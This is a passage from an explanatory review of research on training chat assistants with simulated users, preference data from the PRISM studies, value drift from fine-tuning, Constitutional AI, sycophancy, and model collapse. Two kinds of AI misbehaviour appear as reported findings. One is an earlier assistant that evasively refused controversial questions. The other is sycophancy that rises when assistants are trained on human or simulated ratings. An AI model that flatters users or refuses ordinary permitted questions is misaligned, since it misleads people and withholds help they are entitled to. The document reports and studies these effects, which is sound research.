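| None (original assistant) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-play throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Learned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The win rates have margins of error of just under three points. Real opening messages clearly helped. Adding personas may not have, because the assistant trained with them won only 51.0 per cent of comparisons with the one trained without them. The learned simulator and role-play with real openings started conversations in the same way, so comparing them best isolates the effect of the later messages. The assistant trained on the learned simulator won 60.0 per cent of those comparisons. Realistic follow-up messages therefore helped independently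 of the openings, but the openings probably account for some of the 57.3 per cent in the human study.

The advantage over plain role-play also depended on the task. It was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, followed by 11.8 for role-playing requests and 10.2 for editing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics or in coding and debugging. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on solving the problem, which practice with users doesn't teach. The human study covered only writing, where the benchmark showed some of the largest gaps, so its results shouldn't be applied to programming help.

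Assistants trained on larger learned simulators met more of the requirements: 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent for simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For role-play with personas, Suh and colleagues switched to the newer Qwen3 models and found no significant gain over the original 14-billion-parameter version. Size made a small difference within Qwen3, where the assistant trained on the 32-billion simulator beat the one trained on the 14-billion simulator 53.3 per cent of the time, just outside the margin of error. Even so, using a more capable model for role-play did not make up for the lack of data from users.

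### Is realism the cause?

The controlled design is good evidence that the choice of simulator caused the difference. It is less clear that realism was the reason, because the learned simulator differed from the role-players in many ways at once. Its messages were closer to people's in length, meaning and spelling errors, and it usually stopped when a real user would have. Suh and colleagues found that some such measures roughly predicted which simulators were useful for training, while others, such as capitalisation, did not. Variety or difficulty might also explain part of the benefit. The personas were an attempt to add both by hand and achieved little, but there were only a few of them.

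The assistant in the last row of the table trained on real WildChat conversations, one reply at a time, with no simulated user. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained on the learned simulator and beat all three assistants trained on role-play. Another possible explanation, then, is that the benefit came from contact with real users' messages and that simulating the rest of the conversation added little. However, WildBench favours single-reply training because it also asks for one reply to a real conversation. When the single-reply assistant and the one trained on the learned simulator held full conversations with five different simulators, the latter scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 each time. People did not compare these two assistants, so it is unclear whether they would notice the difference.

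None of the simulators had a real need for what they requested, such as a blog post, so the learned simulator can't have restored human grounding. It did match the user distribution more closely, at least for the English-speaking, mostly technical people who used WildChat. The Prolific participants were a different group, so their preference for the assistant trained with the learned simulator is more convincing than the WildBench result alone.

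The experiment used assistants with 3 billion parameters and repeated the WildBench comparison with 1.5-billion-parameter assistants, where the simulators ranked in the same order. Much larger assistants may already cope with terse or careless users and gain less from the training. Model judges supplied the training reward, so their biases could have affected all the assistants. A learned simulator may also respond unrealistically if the assistant changes during training and writes replies unlike any in the logs.

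*MIMESIS* offers some support from a different setting. Its 9-billion-parameter simulator was trained on human conversations and on 13 awkward behaviours found in them, such as gradually changing the requirements. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, and they did better with each of nine unfamiliar simulated users. But the researchers didn't test the trained agents on people, and because the simulator was deliberately trained to be awkward, it's hard to attribute the gains to realism alone.

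### Role-play training that did help people

A realistic simulator isn't always necessary. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They started with a very detailed image caption, split it into separate facts, removed some of these and had a model rewrite the rest as a casual request. A role-playing simulator that knew the full caption answered the assistant's questions but volunteered nothing. The reward was the share of the hidden facts that reached the final description,

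u = (weight of hidden facts recovered) / (weight of all hidden facts).

If the request omitted four equally important facts and the assistant recovered three, it earned 0.75.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Participants wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering. The trained assistant helped them match reference images significantly better than the original model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

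This success is compatible with the writing study. The simulated user only had to answer factual questions about a picture, and people looking at the same picture would probably answer similarly. The reward also counted specific facts, so the assistant couldn't earn it just by pleasing an agreeable simulator. But participants were matching an assigned image, so the study provides little evidence about helping people whose wishes are vague or change along the way.

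Wu and colleagues give an example of the same skill in programming. A user asks for help splitting a text file into words. The original model assumes that the text should be in lower case and that common words should be removed, and its solution fails. The model trained on role-play asks about these choices first and succeeds. The failed solution scored higher than the question when each reply was rated for helpfulness on its own, but lower when the score accounted for later turns in the conversation.

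In tests with simulated users, Wang and colleagues found that role-play training raised accuracy in mathematics tutoring from 82.3 to 89.3 per cent but lowered a document-editing score from 32.2 to 26.1. Again, role-play did better on the task with right or wrong answers. Training with a simulator they describe as aligned with human behaviour improved both scores. But that simulator had learned from conversations in which a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, so the improvement isn't evidence that human data helps.

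### Learning from what real users wrote next

Developers can also use the complaints in the logs instead of a simulator. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, call this reinforcement learning from human interaction. They had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages and found that 26.5 per cent were further attempts at the same request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction.

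Each such message can produce a preference pair. A model uses the message to rewrite the reply that disappointed the user. The rewrite becomes the preferred response and the earlier reply the rejected one. After Ines's "no good. anything direct?", the model would rewrite the reply about the 8:40 to also mention the direct train at 8:02. The researchers also summarised each user's past conversations as a persona, so that the assistant could learn to adapt to that user's tastes.

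They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons before training and 52.0 per cent after. A version trained on rewrites made without seeing the real users' feedback won 46.3 per cent, so the feedback accounts for less than a third of the gain. Without a reward model to filter out bad rewrites and poor-quality examples, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

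To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's replies in the logged conversations with replies from Llama. As a result, the users' complaints in the training data follow replies that the users never saw.

Ten people each read 50 logged turns and judged the finished models. They preferred the version trained on rewrites to the original Llama model 72.6 per cent of the time, and preferred another version, trained with a reward model that took the persona into account, 74.0 per cent of the time. These rates are higher than the 58.1 per cent in the writing study, but the starting models, tasks and training differed. The judges were also reading other people's conversations and had no request of their own. A separate experiment on mathematics and science replaced real follow-up messages with simulated users who pointed out where a solution had gone wrong.

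### Simulated users that rate every reply

Most real users continue a conversation without saying whether they are satisfied. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) therefore trains simulators to write a private assessment before each message. The assessment includes a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction and a summary of any complaint. The assistant doesn't see the assessment, but the rating can serve as its reward, so no separate judge is needed.

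Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred these ratings from the conversations because WildChat's users had never given any, so the simulators learned one model's estimate of users' satisfaction. The researchers checked the results on 909 SimulatorArena conversations, in which people had rated the assistants they talked to. The smallest trained simulator had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.24 for the same-sized model given only a prompt, but it was still a rough guide to their opinions.

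The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulator | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 28.8% |
| Role-play | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-play | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Learned, messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Learned, with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Learned, with private assessments | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

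Training needed less than half the computation when the simulator's own ratings were the reward, and the assistant did at least as well. The differences between simulators are small, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. People did not test any of these assistants.

In the table's newer experiment, the learned simulator has an advantage of 0.8 points over role-play with real openings. The advantage was 5.1 points in a similar test by Suh and colleagues with the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. The newer experiment used smaller simulators and a different judge, and its conversations lasted three exchanges instead of five, which left less time for unrealistic behaviour to matter.

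## PRISM-X: whose values and preferences a simulated user carries

If a simulated user's ratings serve as the reward, the assistant learns to produce responses that the simulator rates highly, which helps real users only if the simulator's preferences match theirs. To check this, researchers need people's own judgements of an assistant and enough information about each person to simulate them, and the PRISM dataset has both. Some of its participants later returned for an experiment called PRISM-X, in which GPT-4o simulated each of them and ranked the same assistants they had ranked.

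### Fifteen hundred people and their stated values

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through Prolific in late 2023. The group included British and American samples that roughly matched each country's census for age, gender and ethnicity.

In an initial survey, participants described their values in their own words, for example what they would want to teach their children. They also wrote instructions for how an AI should behave, which the researchers call a "constitution", and rated how important particular qualities were in a model. Most wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, but they disagreed about whether a model should share their values. On average they rated the importance of shared values at 54 out of 100, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

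Each participant then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about a subject on which people around them disagree. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, all linked to the participant's profile.

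The ratings show that model rankings depend on whom a developer asks. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, while Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Kirk and colleagues found that a model chosen for everyone by a random group of 100 men tended to suit other people less well than one chosen by a representative group of the same size. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being someone's favourite when it appeared with three others.

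The sample still overrepresents white, Western and educated people. Because two thirds of the conversations had to be about values or controversies, PRISM is better evidence of what people think about those subjects than of how often they raise them with a chatbot.

### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for which 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, returned in September 2025. The share using language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 per cent, but 92 per cent agreed that the constitution they had written in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

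They compared four assistants, all based on Meta's Llama models:

- **Original:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without further training.
- **Jointly tuned:** the same model after training on all the PRISM participants' ratings.
- **Individually tuned:** the same model after training on those ratings, with a short learned code for each participant.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model that received a written description of the participant, either basic demographics or a fuller summary of their preferences.

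Participants talked to all four assistants side by side in four rounds, without knowing which was which. Three rounds used the PRISM conversation types and one was about emotional wellbeing. After each round, participants ranked the assistants and scored them from 0 to 100.

The individually tuned assistant scored 5.8 points higher than the original, and the jointly tuned one scored 4.3 points higher. The prompted assistant scored 3.6 points lower. Training on people's ratings helped, but tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points. Reply length accounts for part of these differences, because participants tended to choose longer replies. Opening replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted assistant, 306 from the original and 355 from the tuned ones.

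### GPT-4o in the participants' place

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, constitution and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the person had in a round and ranked the assistants. In the other, it held its own conversations with the assistants before ranking them.

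For the group as a whole, the simulation worked well. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how strongly people and simulated users favoured each assistant. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.99 when GPT-4o judged the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. A high correlation is easier to reach with only four assistants, but the simulated users who held their own conversations also put all four in the same order as people did, and those who judged the human conversations swapped only the top two.

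Agreement with individuals was much lower. The researchers measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair at a time. Four assistants make six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6.

Suppose a participant ranks the assistants, from best to worst, as individually tuned, jointly tuned, original, prompted, and GPT-4o ranks them as jointly tuned, individually tuned, prompted, original. Both rankings put the two tuned assistants above the other two, so four of the six pairs are in the same order. The top pair and the bottom pair are reversed, so τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, reversed ones score −1, and random ones average 0.

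| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average tau | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The participant's own scores, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o ordered about 61 per cent of pairs the way the participant did, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent.

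The bottom row suggests how much agreement is possible, since people's own scores and rankings didn't always match. People gave both in the same session, however, and might agree with themselves less if they repeated the experiment a month later. The 0.11 is also a harsh measure, because the participant might have ranked the assistants differently after the conversations that GPT-4o had. Giving the simulated user the participant's real opening message made little difference.

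The simulation can match the group well and individuals poorly because errors about individuals can cancel out over 1,855 rounds. GPT-4o and the participants favoured longer answers to a similar degree, and the assistants' popularity roughly followed the length of their replies. A simulator that had no information about the participants could therefore have got most of the overall ranking right by favouring longer answers. A mostly correct ranking may be enough for a developer choosing one assistant for the general public, but it doesn't show what a particular person would prefer or whether a minority dislikes the winner.

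### The assistant listed first

The researchers shuffled the four assistants in every round, so each position should have held the favourite about a quarter of the time. People's choices came close to this.

| Position of the favourite | People | GPT-4o judging transcripts | GPT-4o after its own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

After its own conversations, GPT-4o was about six times as likely to choose the assistant listed first as the one listed last. Shuffling the list prevents this bias from favouring any assistant overall, but the bias can still distort the ranking in each round, which helps explain the low agreement with individuals. A developer who collected simulated preferences without shuffling could mistake the effect of list order for the users' preferences.

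### Missing arguments

When GPT-4o chose the topic, it favoured general policy questions such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Some subjects came up only in the human conversations, including abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and immigration to Britain. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes models avoid raising politically sensitive topics. People also discussed events after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

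The simulated participants received the same instructions as the real ones, including one to discuss something controversial. They also had the profiles of people who might have strong views on abortion, but these didn't outweigh GPT-4o's training. An assistant trained only with these simulated users would encounter few of the disagreements PRISM was designed to record.

The simulated participants also resembled one another much more than the real ones did. The difference was greatest in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where real participants varied most and GPT-4o's messages remained similar. GPT-4o often repeated details from the profile, so it could sound like a specific person without adding anything new about them. A simulator given the detail that Ines cares about her family might mention this when asking for a train, but it would still have no information about the walking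 frame.

### Flattery that feeds on itself

The two kinds of conversation also developed differently. GPT-5.4 scored every message for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. In the human conversations, the assistants were more sycophantic than the people, and a more sycophantic message from either side predicted a slightly more sycophantic reply. The coefficient for the user's effect on the assistant was 0.151.

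In the simulated conversations, the user was more sycophantic than the assistant. When the simulated user became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become less so in its next message (−0.084). These are associations between a model's scores, so they don't prove that one side's flattery affected the other's. But a developer who used GPT-4o to simulate users when testing whether an assistant becomes more flattering during a long conversation could miss a pattern that appears with people.

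All these results come from a 2024 model given a written profile. Kirk and colleagues call this a relatively naive way to simulate users and don't treat it as the limit of what simulation can achieve. A simulator trained on people's messages might choose more realistic topics. But WildChat lacks the detailed profiles that such a simulator would need to learn how values differ from person to person.

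### Fine-tuning data and political stances

Simulated users can influence an assistant's values through the conversations and ratings they produce. But the assistant may already have learned many of its stances from the example responses used in supervised fine-tuning, as Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts*.

They adapted 550 questions from PRISM participants' prompts, covering 11 topics such as abortion and immigration. At intervals during training, they had a model answer each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The model's value on topic T is the average of those probabilities,

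v(T) = E[ p(stance | question, answer, T) ],

and its drift is the change in that average over a stage of training.

The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on either WildChat or Stanford's model-written Alpaca data. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 0.38, and that share neared its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. Training it on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts resembled the leanings of the datasets, as 72.3 per cent of the sampled WildChat examples on these topics were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive.

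Models wrote the assistant turns in both WildChat and Alpaca, so this is not a comparison of human and synthetic data. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's neutrality reflects GPT-3.5's tendency not to take sides. The questions differ too, since people wrote WildChat's and a model wrote most of Alpaca's. A cleaner test would have people and a model answer the same questions, then train one assistant on each set of answers.

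The comparison shows that developers can set an assistant's political stances without meaning to, because they generally choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. A model trained on WildChat's replies learns how a chatbot answered people's questions.

The team then trained the fine-tuned models on two popular collections of preference data. They report that this changed the models' stances little or not at all, which slightly understates the effect. On climate change, one training method raised the supportive share by 0.27. Most changes were smaller. The team suggests, plausibly, that this is because the preferred and rejected responses in these collections usually take similar stances and differ more in style or length.

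To test this explanation, they had a model write pairs of responses that took opposite sides. Training on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) now changed the models' stances substantially, especially when the preferred side was one the model already leaned towards. Proximal policy optimisation hardly changed them, probably because it penalises the model for moving far from where it started. Preference data can therefore teach values, but only if the paired responses express different values and the training method lets the model change enough.

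### Small majorities become larger ones

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mixture of opinions directly. They used American survey questions on which two groups gave different majority answers, including 200 on which Democrats and Republicans differed. They put half the questions into the training data, each in 25 rewordings, and held back the other half. They made 11 versions of the data, varying the share of examples with the first group's answer, p, from 0 to 100 per cent.

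After training, they counted the questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer, n₁ and n₂, and calculated its agreement with the first group:

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

If 70 per cent of the examples give the Democrats' answer and the trained model agrees with Democrats 84 per cent of the time, it has amplified the imbalance by 14 points. Llama 3.1 8B averaged close to that, 13.8 points, after supervised fine-tuning on the party questions.

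The researchers tried three models, three pairs of groups and five sequences of training methods. On the questions covered in training, 44 of the 45 combinations amplified the imbalance on average. Only two did so on held-out questions, where the models generally moved towards the majority in the data, but by less than its size would suggest.

Some amplification is almost inevitable when a model must choose one answer. A model that had learned a 70 to 30 split perfectly would still give the majority answer every time if it always chose the most likely option. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the full probabilities. The amplification was smaller by this measure but still present. It mostly disappeared when they trained the models to reason before answering.

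This makes the choice of contributors more important when collecting conversations. OpenAssistant's volunteers were mostly young men, and if their views differ from other people's, a model trained on their answers could favour those views more strongly than the dataset does.

A model's lean toward one group can also be hard to remove. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an evenly mixed dataset brought the models back close to neutral, but DPO on the same mixture left them near where they had started, and correcting the most one-sided models required a clear majority of examples from the other group.

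### Opinions passed on through arithmetic

The researchers then tested distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They took pairs of Llama models trained to lean in opposite directions and had every model answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests. WinoGrande asks which of two things a sentence refers to, MMLU contains exam questions, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems. None of them surveys opinions. The researchers then trained smaller models, the students, on those answers.

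The students took on some of their teachers' opinions. Liu and colleagues measured this by taking the agreement score of the student whose teacher leaned towards the first group and subtracting the score of the student whose teacher leaned towards the second. The difference was positive for all three tests, all three pairs of groups and all three student models, two of which came from different model families than the teacher. It was also present on survey questions the teachers had not been trained on.

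The researchers had given the teacher models unusually strong leanings, and the student models were small, so the effect could be weaker between ordinary commercial models. But it suggests that even a self-chat conversation about fixing an app or adding up a bill can carry the values of the model that wrote it. Models trained on Baize or UltraChat could still pick up ChatGPT's leanings even if the political conversations were removed.

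### Values in a written list

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) make a case for deliberately having models write value data. They describe how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels identifying harmful responses. The human guidance came from 16 short principles and a few worked examples.

The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model answers, often harmfully. It then receives instructions to criticise its answer according to one of the principles and then rewrite it. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and advises against it. The process repeats with other randomly chosen principles, and the revised answers become examples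 for supervised fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and another model chooses between them according to a principle. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". These choices become preference data for reinforcement learning. The team used 182,831 such comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so a large part of the preference data still came from people.

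The main argument for this approach is that anyone can read its 16 principles and object to one. Training on human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels, which companies often keep private. Bai and colleagues point out that even when companies publish the labels, nobody can read them all and work out their combined effect.

The team's own earlier labels illustrate the problem. They had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response, and the workers often rewarded evasive ones. The resulting assistant refused controversial questions and could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation, though nobody had decided that it should. With written principles, the team could reword them when the assistant became too preachy, without collecting new labels.

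In tests, crowdworkers judged the new assistant more harmless than one trained on the human labels. The comparison somewhat favors the new assistant, because the testers had instructions to prefer responses that weren't evasive and the labelers did not. Better instructions might have improved the human labels too.

The judging model also has to interpret much of what a readable principle means. "Wise" and "friendly" don't settle how to answer a question about abortion, so the model has to rely on what it learned from other text, and the leanings it picked up there are as hard to inspect as those in a large set of labels. With too much training, the assistant began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers to harmful prompts, although no principle required them.

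Anthropic has since extended the method. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document that anyone may reuse. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post introducing it, the company's model Claude uses the document to write conversations, responses and rankings for training later versions. A model can thus do all the writing and judging, while people contribute values mainly through the constitution's text. Publishing the constitution lets outsiders tell which behaviour Anthropic intended, though Anthropic warns in the post that there is a gap between that intention and what its models do.

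### Who writes the principles

Bai and colleagues chose their 16 principles for research, in a way they call ad hoc, and recommended that a larger group rewrite them. Anthropic sought comments on its newer document from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. PRISM's participants wrote 1,500 constitutions of their own. They disagreed about whether a model should share its user's values, which suggests that no single document would satisfy them all.

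People may also describe their own preferences poorly. In PRISM, the qualities participants called important in the survey were only weakly related to the reasons they gave for choosing a response during a conversation. In PRISM-X, the assistant that received a written description of each participant did worse than the ones trained on ratings. Its shorter replies explain much of the gap, and larger models might use a description better. The result is still some reason to keep collecting people's reactions to actual responses, which can reveal preferences they didn't think to mention.

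### Human ratings reward flattery too

Those reactions have their own bias. In PRISM-X, training on participants' ratings made the assistants more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants then scored sycophantic assistants higher, even after the researchers controlled for answer length and specificity. Specificity raised scores about twice as much as sycophancy did, so participants weren't responding only to flattery.

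This fits earlier evidence from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which tracks a large assistant as it trained against a reward model based partly on human preferences. The assistant increasingly adjusted its answers and its feedback on users' work to suit the user's opinion, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites several works that also suggest the cause is preference data that favours agreeable responses.

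Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) object in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often correct, since a good assistant should confirm a user's true claims. They had a model grade how much the responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and compared the preferred responses with the rejected ones.

| Collection | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference |
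|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Ties were the most common result, and some of the differences came from cases where the user was right. Both findings weaken the simple account that human ratings teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is an exception, because the difference in favour of agreement rose to 23.4 points there when users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred less agreement in such cases, by 2.3 points. The two projects used different people and instructions, so developers may be able to reduce the bias by changing how they collect ratings.

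Model judges don't avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had a model turn each into scoring instructions. They then trained a small Llama model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed the value. Emphasising it raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Because they chose the values for this effect, and values chosen at random pushed the results in both directions, the experiment doesn't show that written principles usually cause inappropriate agreement. But a reader who sees "be supportive" on a public list might think it harmless and not guess how a judge would apply it.

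When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants, it favoured sycophantic assistants about as strongly as the participants did, so using simulated users doesn't remove this bias either.

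## Model collapse: training repeatedly on model-written text

An assistant trained on model-written conversations may later write the conversations that train its successor. Each round can lose some information about how people behave, and the losses can add up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this process model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023), after first calling it "model dementia". A model loses rare content in early collapse, then blends different kinds of content in late collapse, when its outputs often become nearly uniform.

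### How rare behaviour disappears

Suppose that 1 per cent of users reject an answer with a bare "no good", as Ines did, and that a developer trains a model on 200 sampled conversations. On average, two of them will contain this behaviour. The chance that none will is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

If none of the 200 sampled conversations includes a "no good" user, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's conversations, the behaviour can't return. Even if it survives, its frequency changes by chance. A model trained on a sample with four such conversations learns that 2 per cent of users behave this way, and the frequency shifts by chance again when that model generates its own 200 conversations. Shumailov and colleagues point out that eventually only one behaviour remains, even if every model copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. The "no good" users have a 99 per cent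 chance of vanishing and a 1 per cent chance of becoming the only users left.

Overall diversity falls much more slowly. It can be measured as the probability that two randomly chosen conversations show different behaviour. If a model has learned from n conversations, two of its outputs have a 1/n chance of copying the same one, in which case they are alike. Otherwise they differ as often as two conversations from the previous generation. Therefore

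expected diversity after a generation = (1 − 1/n) × diversity before it.

With 200 conversations, each generation keeps 99.5 per cent of the diversity, and losing half of it takes about 138 generations.

| Generation | Expected diversity remaining | Chance that the 1% behaviour is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 13% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 28% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 53% |
| 10 | 95.1% | about 70% |

A developer who tracked only overall diversity would see almost no change after ten generations, although the behaviour had probably disappeared. A larger dataset helps, but rarer behaviour can still be lost. In a dataset the size of Baize's 111,500 conversations, something that 1 per cent of users do is practically certain to appear, but something that one user in 100,000 does would be missing about a third of the time.

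### Cautious sampling and selective filters

Random loss is slow enough that other causes, such as a low temperature setting, can matter more. At temperature T, the probability p of a choice becomes proportional to p^(1/T). If "no good" were a single choice with a probability of 1 per cent, a temperature of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.14 per cent. The chance of finding no example in 200 conversations would rise from 13 to 75 per cent in a single generation.

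Another common setting, top-p, can remove the behaviour completely. At a top-p of 0.95, the model chooses only from the most likely options that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, so it would never choose an option with a 1 per cent probability when the alternative had 99. Real models choose one token at a time, and a user can express displeasure in many ways, so the effect on whole conversations will be less clear-cut. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, likewise warn that settings that favour likely outputs remove rare cases from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

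Filters can have a similar effect. If a filter keeps "no good" conversations half as often as others, their share roughly halves with each generation, from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent after five. APIGen-MT's filter for successful conversations, for example, excludes those in which the user gives up. Scoring can also shift the data towards whatever the scorer rates highly. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) cites earlier work showing that repeated selection by a reward model acts as a hidden form of preference training.

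An experiment with logic expressions shows that quality can improve while diversity disappears. *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) describes training a small model on 10,000 true expressions built from words such as "and", "or" and "not". Each model then generated 10,000 expressions to train the next one from scratch. The share of true expressions fell by about 20 per cent at first, but by the sixth generation every expression was true. By the thirty-ninth, the outputs had no measurable diversity left.

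Random loss can't explain this, because with 10,000 samples the formula above predicts a loss of only about 0.4 per cent over 39 generations. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 probably favoured common expressions each time, and errors in the models' learning may have contributed. A developer who checked only whether the expressions were correct would have thought the training was going well.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia text

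Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave it successive blocks of 64 tokens and had it write the next 64. They fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

Training on the real articles reduced the model's perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text from 115 to 34 (lower is better). When later models trained only on model-written text, perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, the decline was minor. The difference was large, but the models given original data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human text.

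In one example, the prompt was a passage about English church towers, and the first model continued it with a muddled account of revival architecture. By the ninth generation, the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later models' outputs also became less varied, with more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but they included errors that the first model would almost never have produced.

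The experiment's results reflect how the text was generated as well as random loss. The researchers used beam search, which compares several continuations to find a highly probable one and so strongly favours common wording. When they penalised repetition, perplexity roughly doubled. However, the blocks that prompted each continuation always came from the human articles, even in the version that supposedly kept no human data. A developer who starts each round of self-chat with new questions from people provides a similar link to human writing, but only at the beginning of each conversation.

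Some other reports of rapid collapse may result from a software setting. A random seed determines the sequence of random numbers that a program uses to choose tokens. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same random numbers if the developer sets one seed for the batch. Sampling then repeatedly favors certain words across unrelated texts. If the developer trains on those texts and uses the same seed again, sampling favors those words even more strongly.

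In their test with StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the same random seed was reused. Changing the seed each generation kept the share at 0.95. Giving every request its own seed preserved the variety of word sequences in all seven models that had lost it quickly, but three models still became incoherent, which the measure of unique sequences didn't detect. Reusing seeds probably doesn't affect Shumailov and colleagues' result, because they used beam search, which normally makes no random choices. It could easily affect self-chat, since developers generate thousands of conversations at once, but fixing it takes one line of code.

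### Replacing the data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) disputes the assumption that each generation's data replaces everything before it, arguing that developers more often add new text to what they already have.

The paper compares the two approaches mathematically using linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The first model learns from T real examples with d inputs each, and σ² measures the random noise in the numbers it must predict. Each fitted model then generates T new examples, again with noise, for its successor. If the new examples replace the old ones, the expected error of the nth model on real data is

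E_replace = [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × n.

If they accumulate, it is

E_accumulate = [σ²d / (T − d − 1)] × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, replacement gives ten times the first model's error, while accumulation gives about 1.55 times. The error grows less under accumulation because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise shifts the model by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

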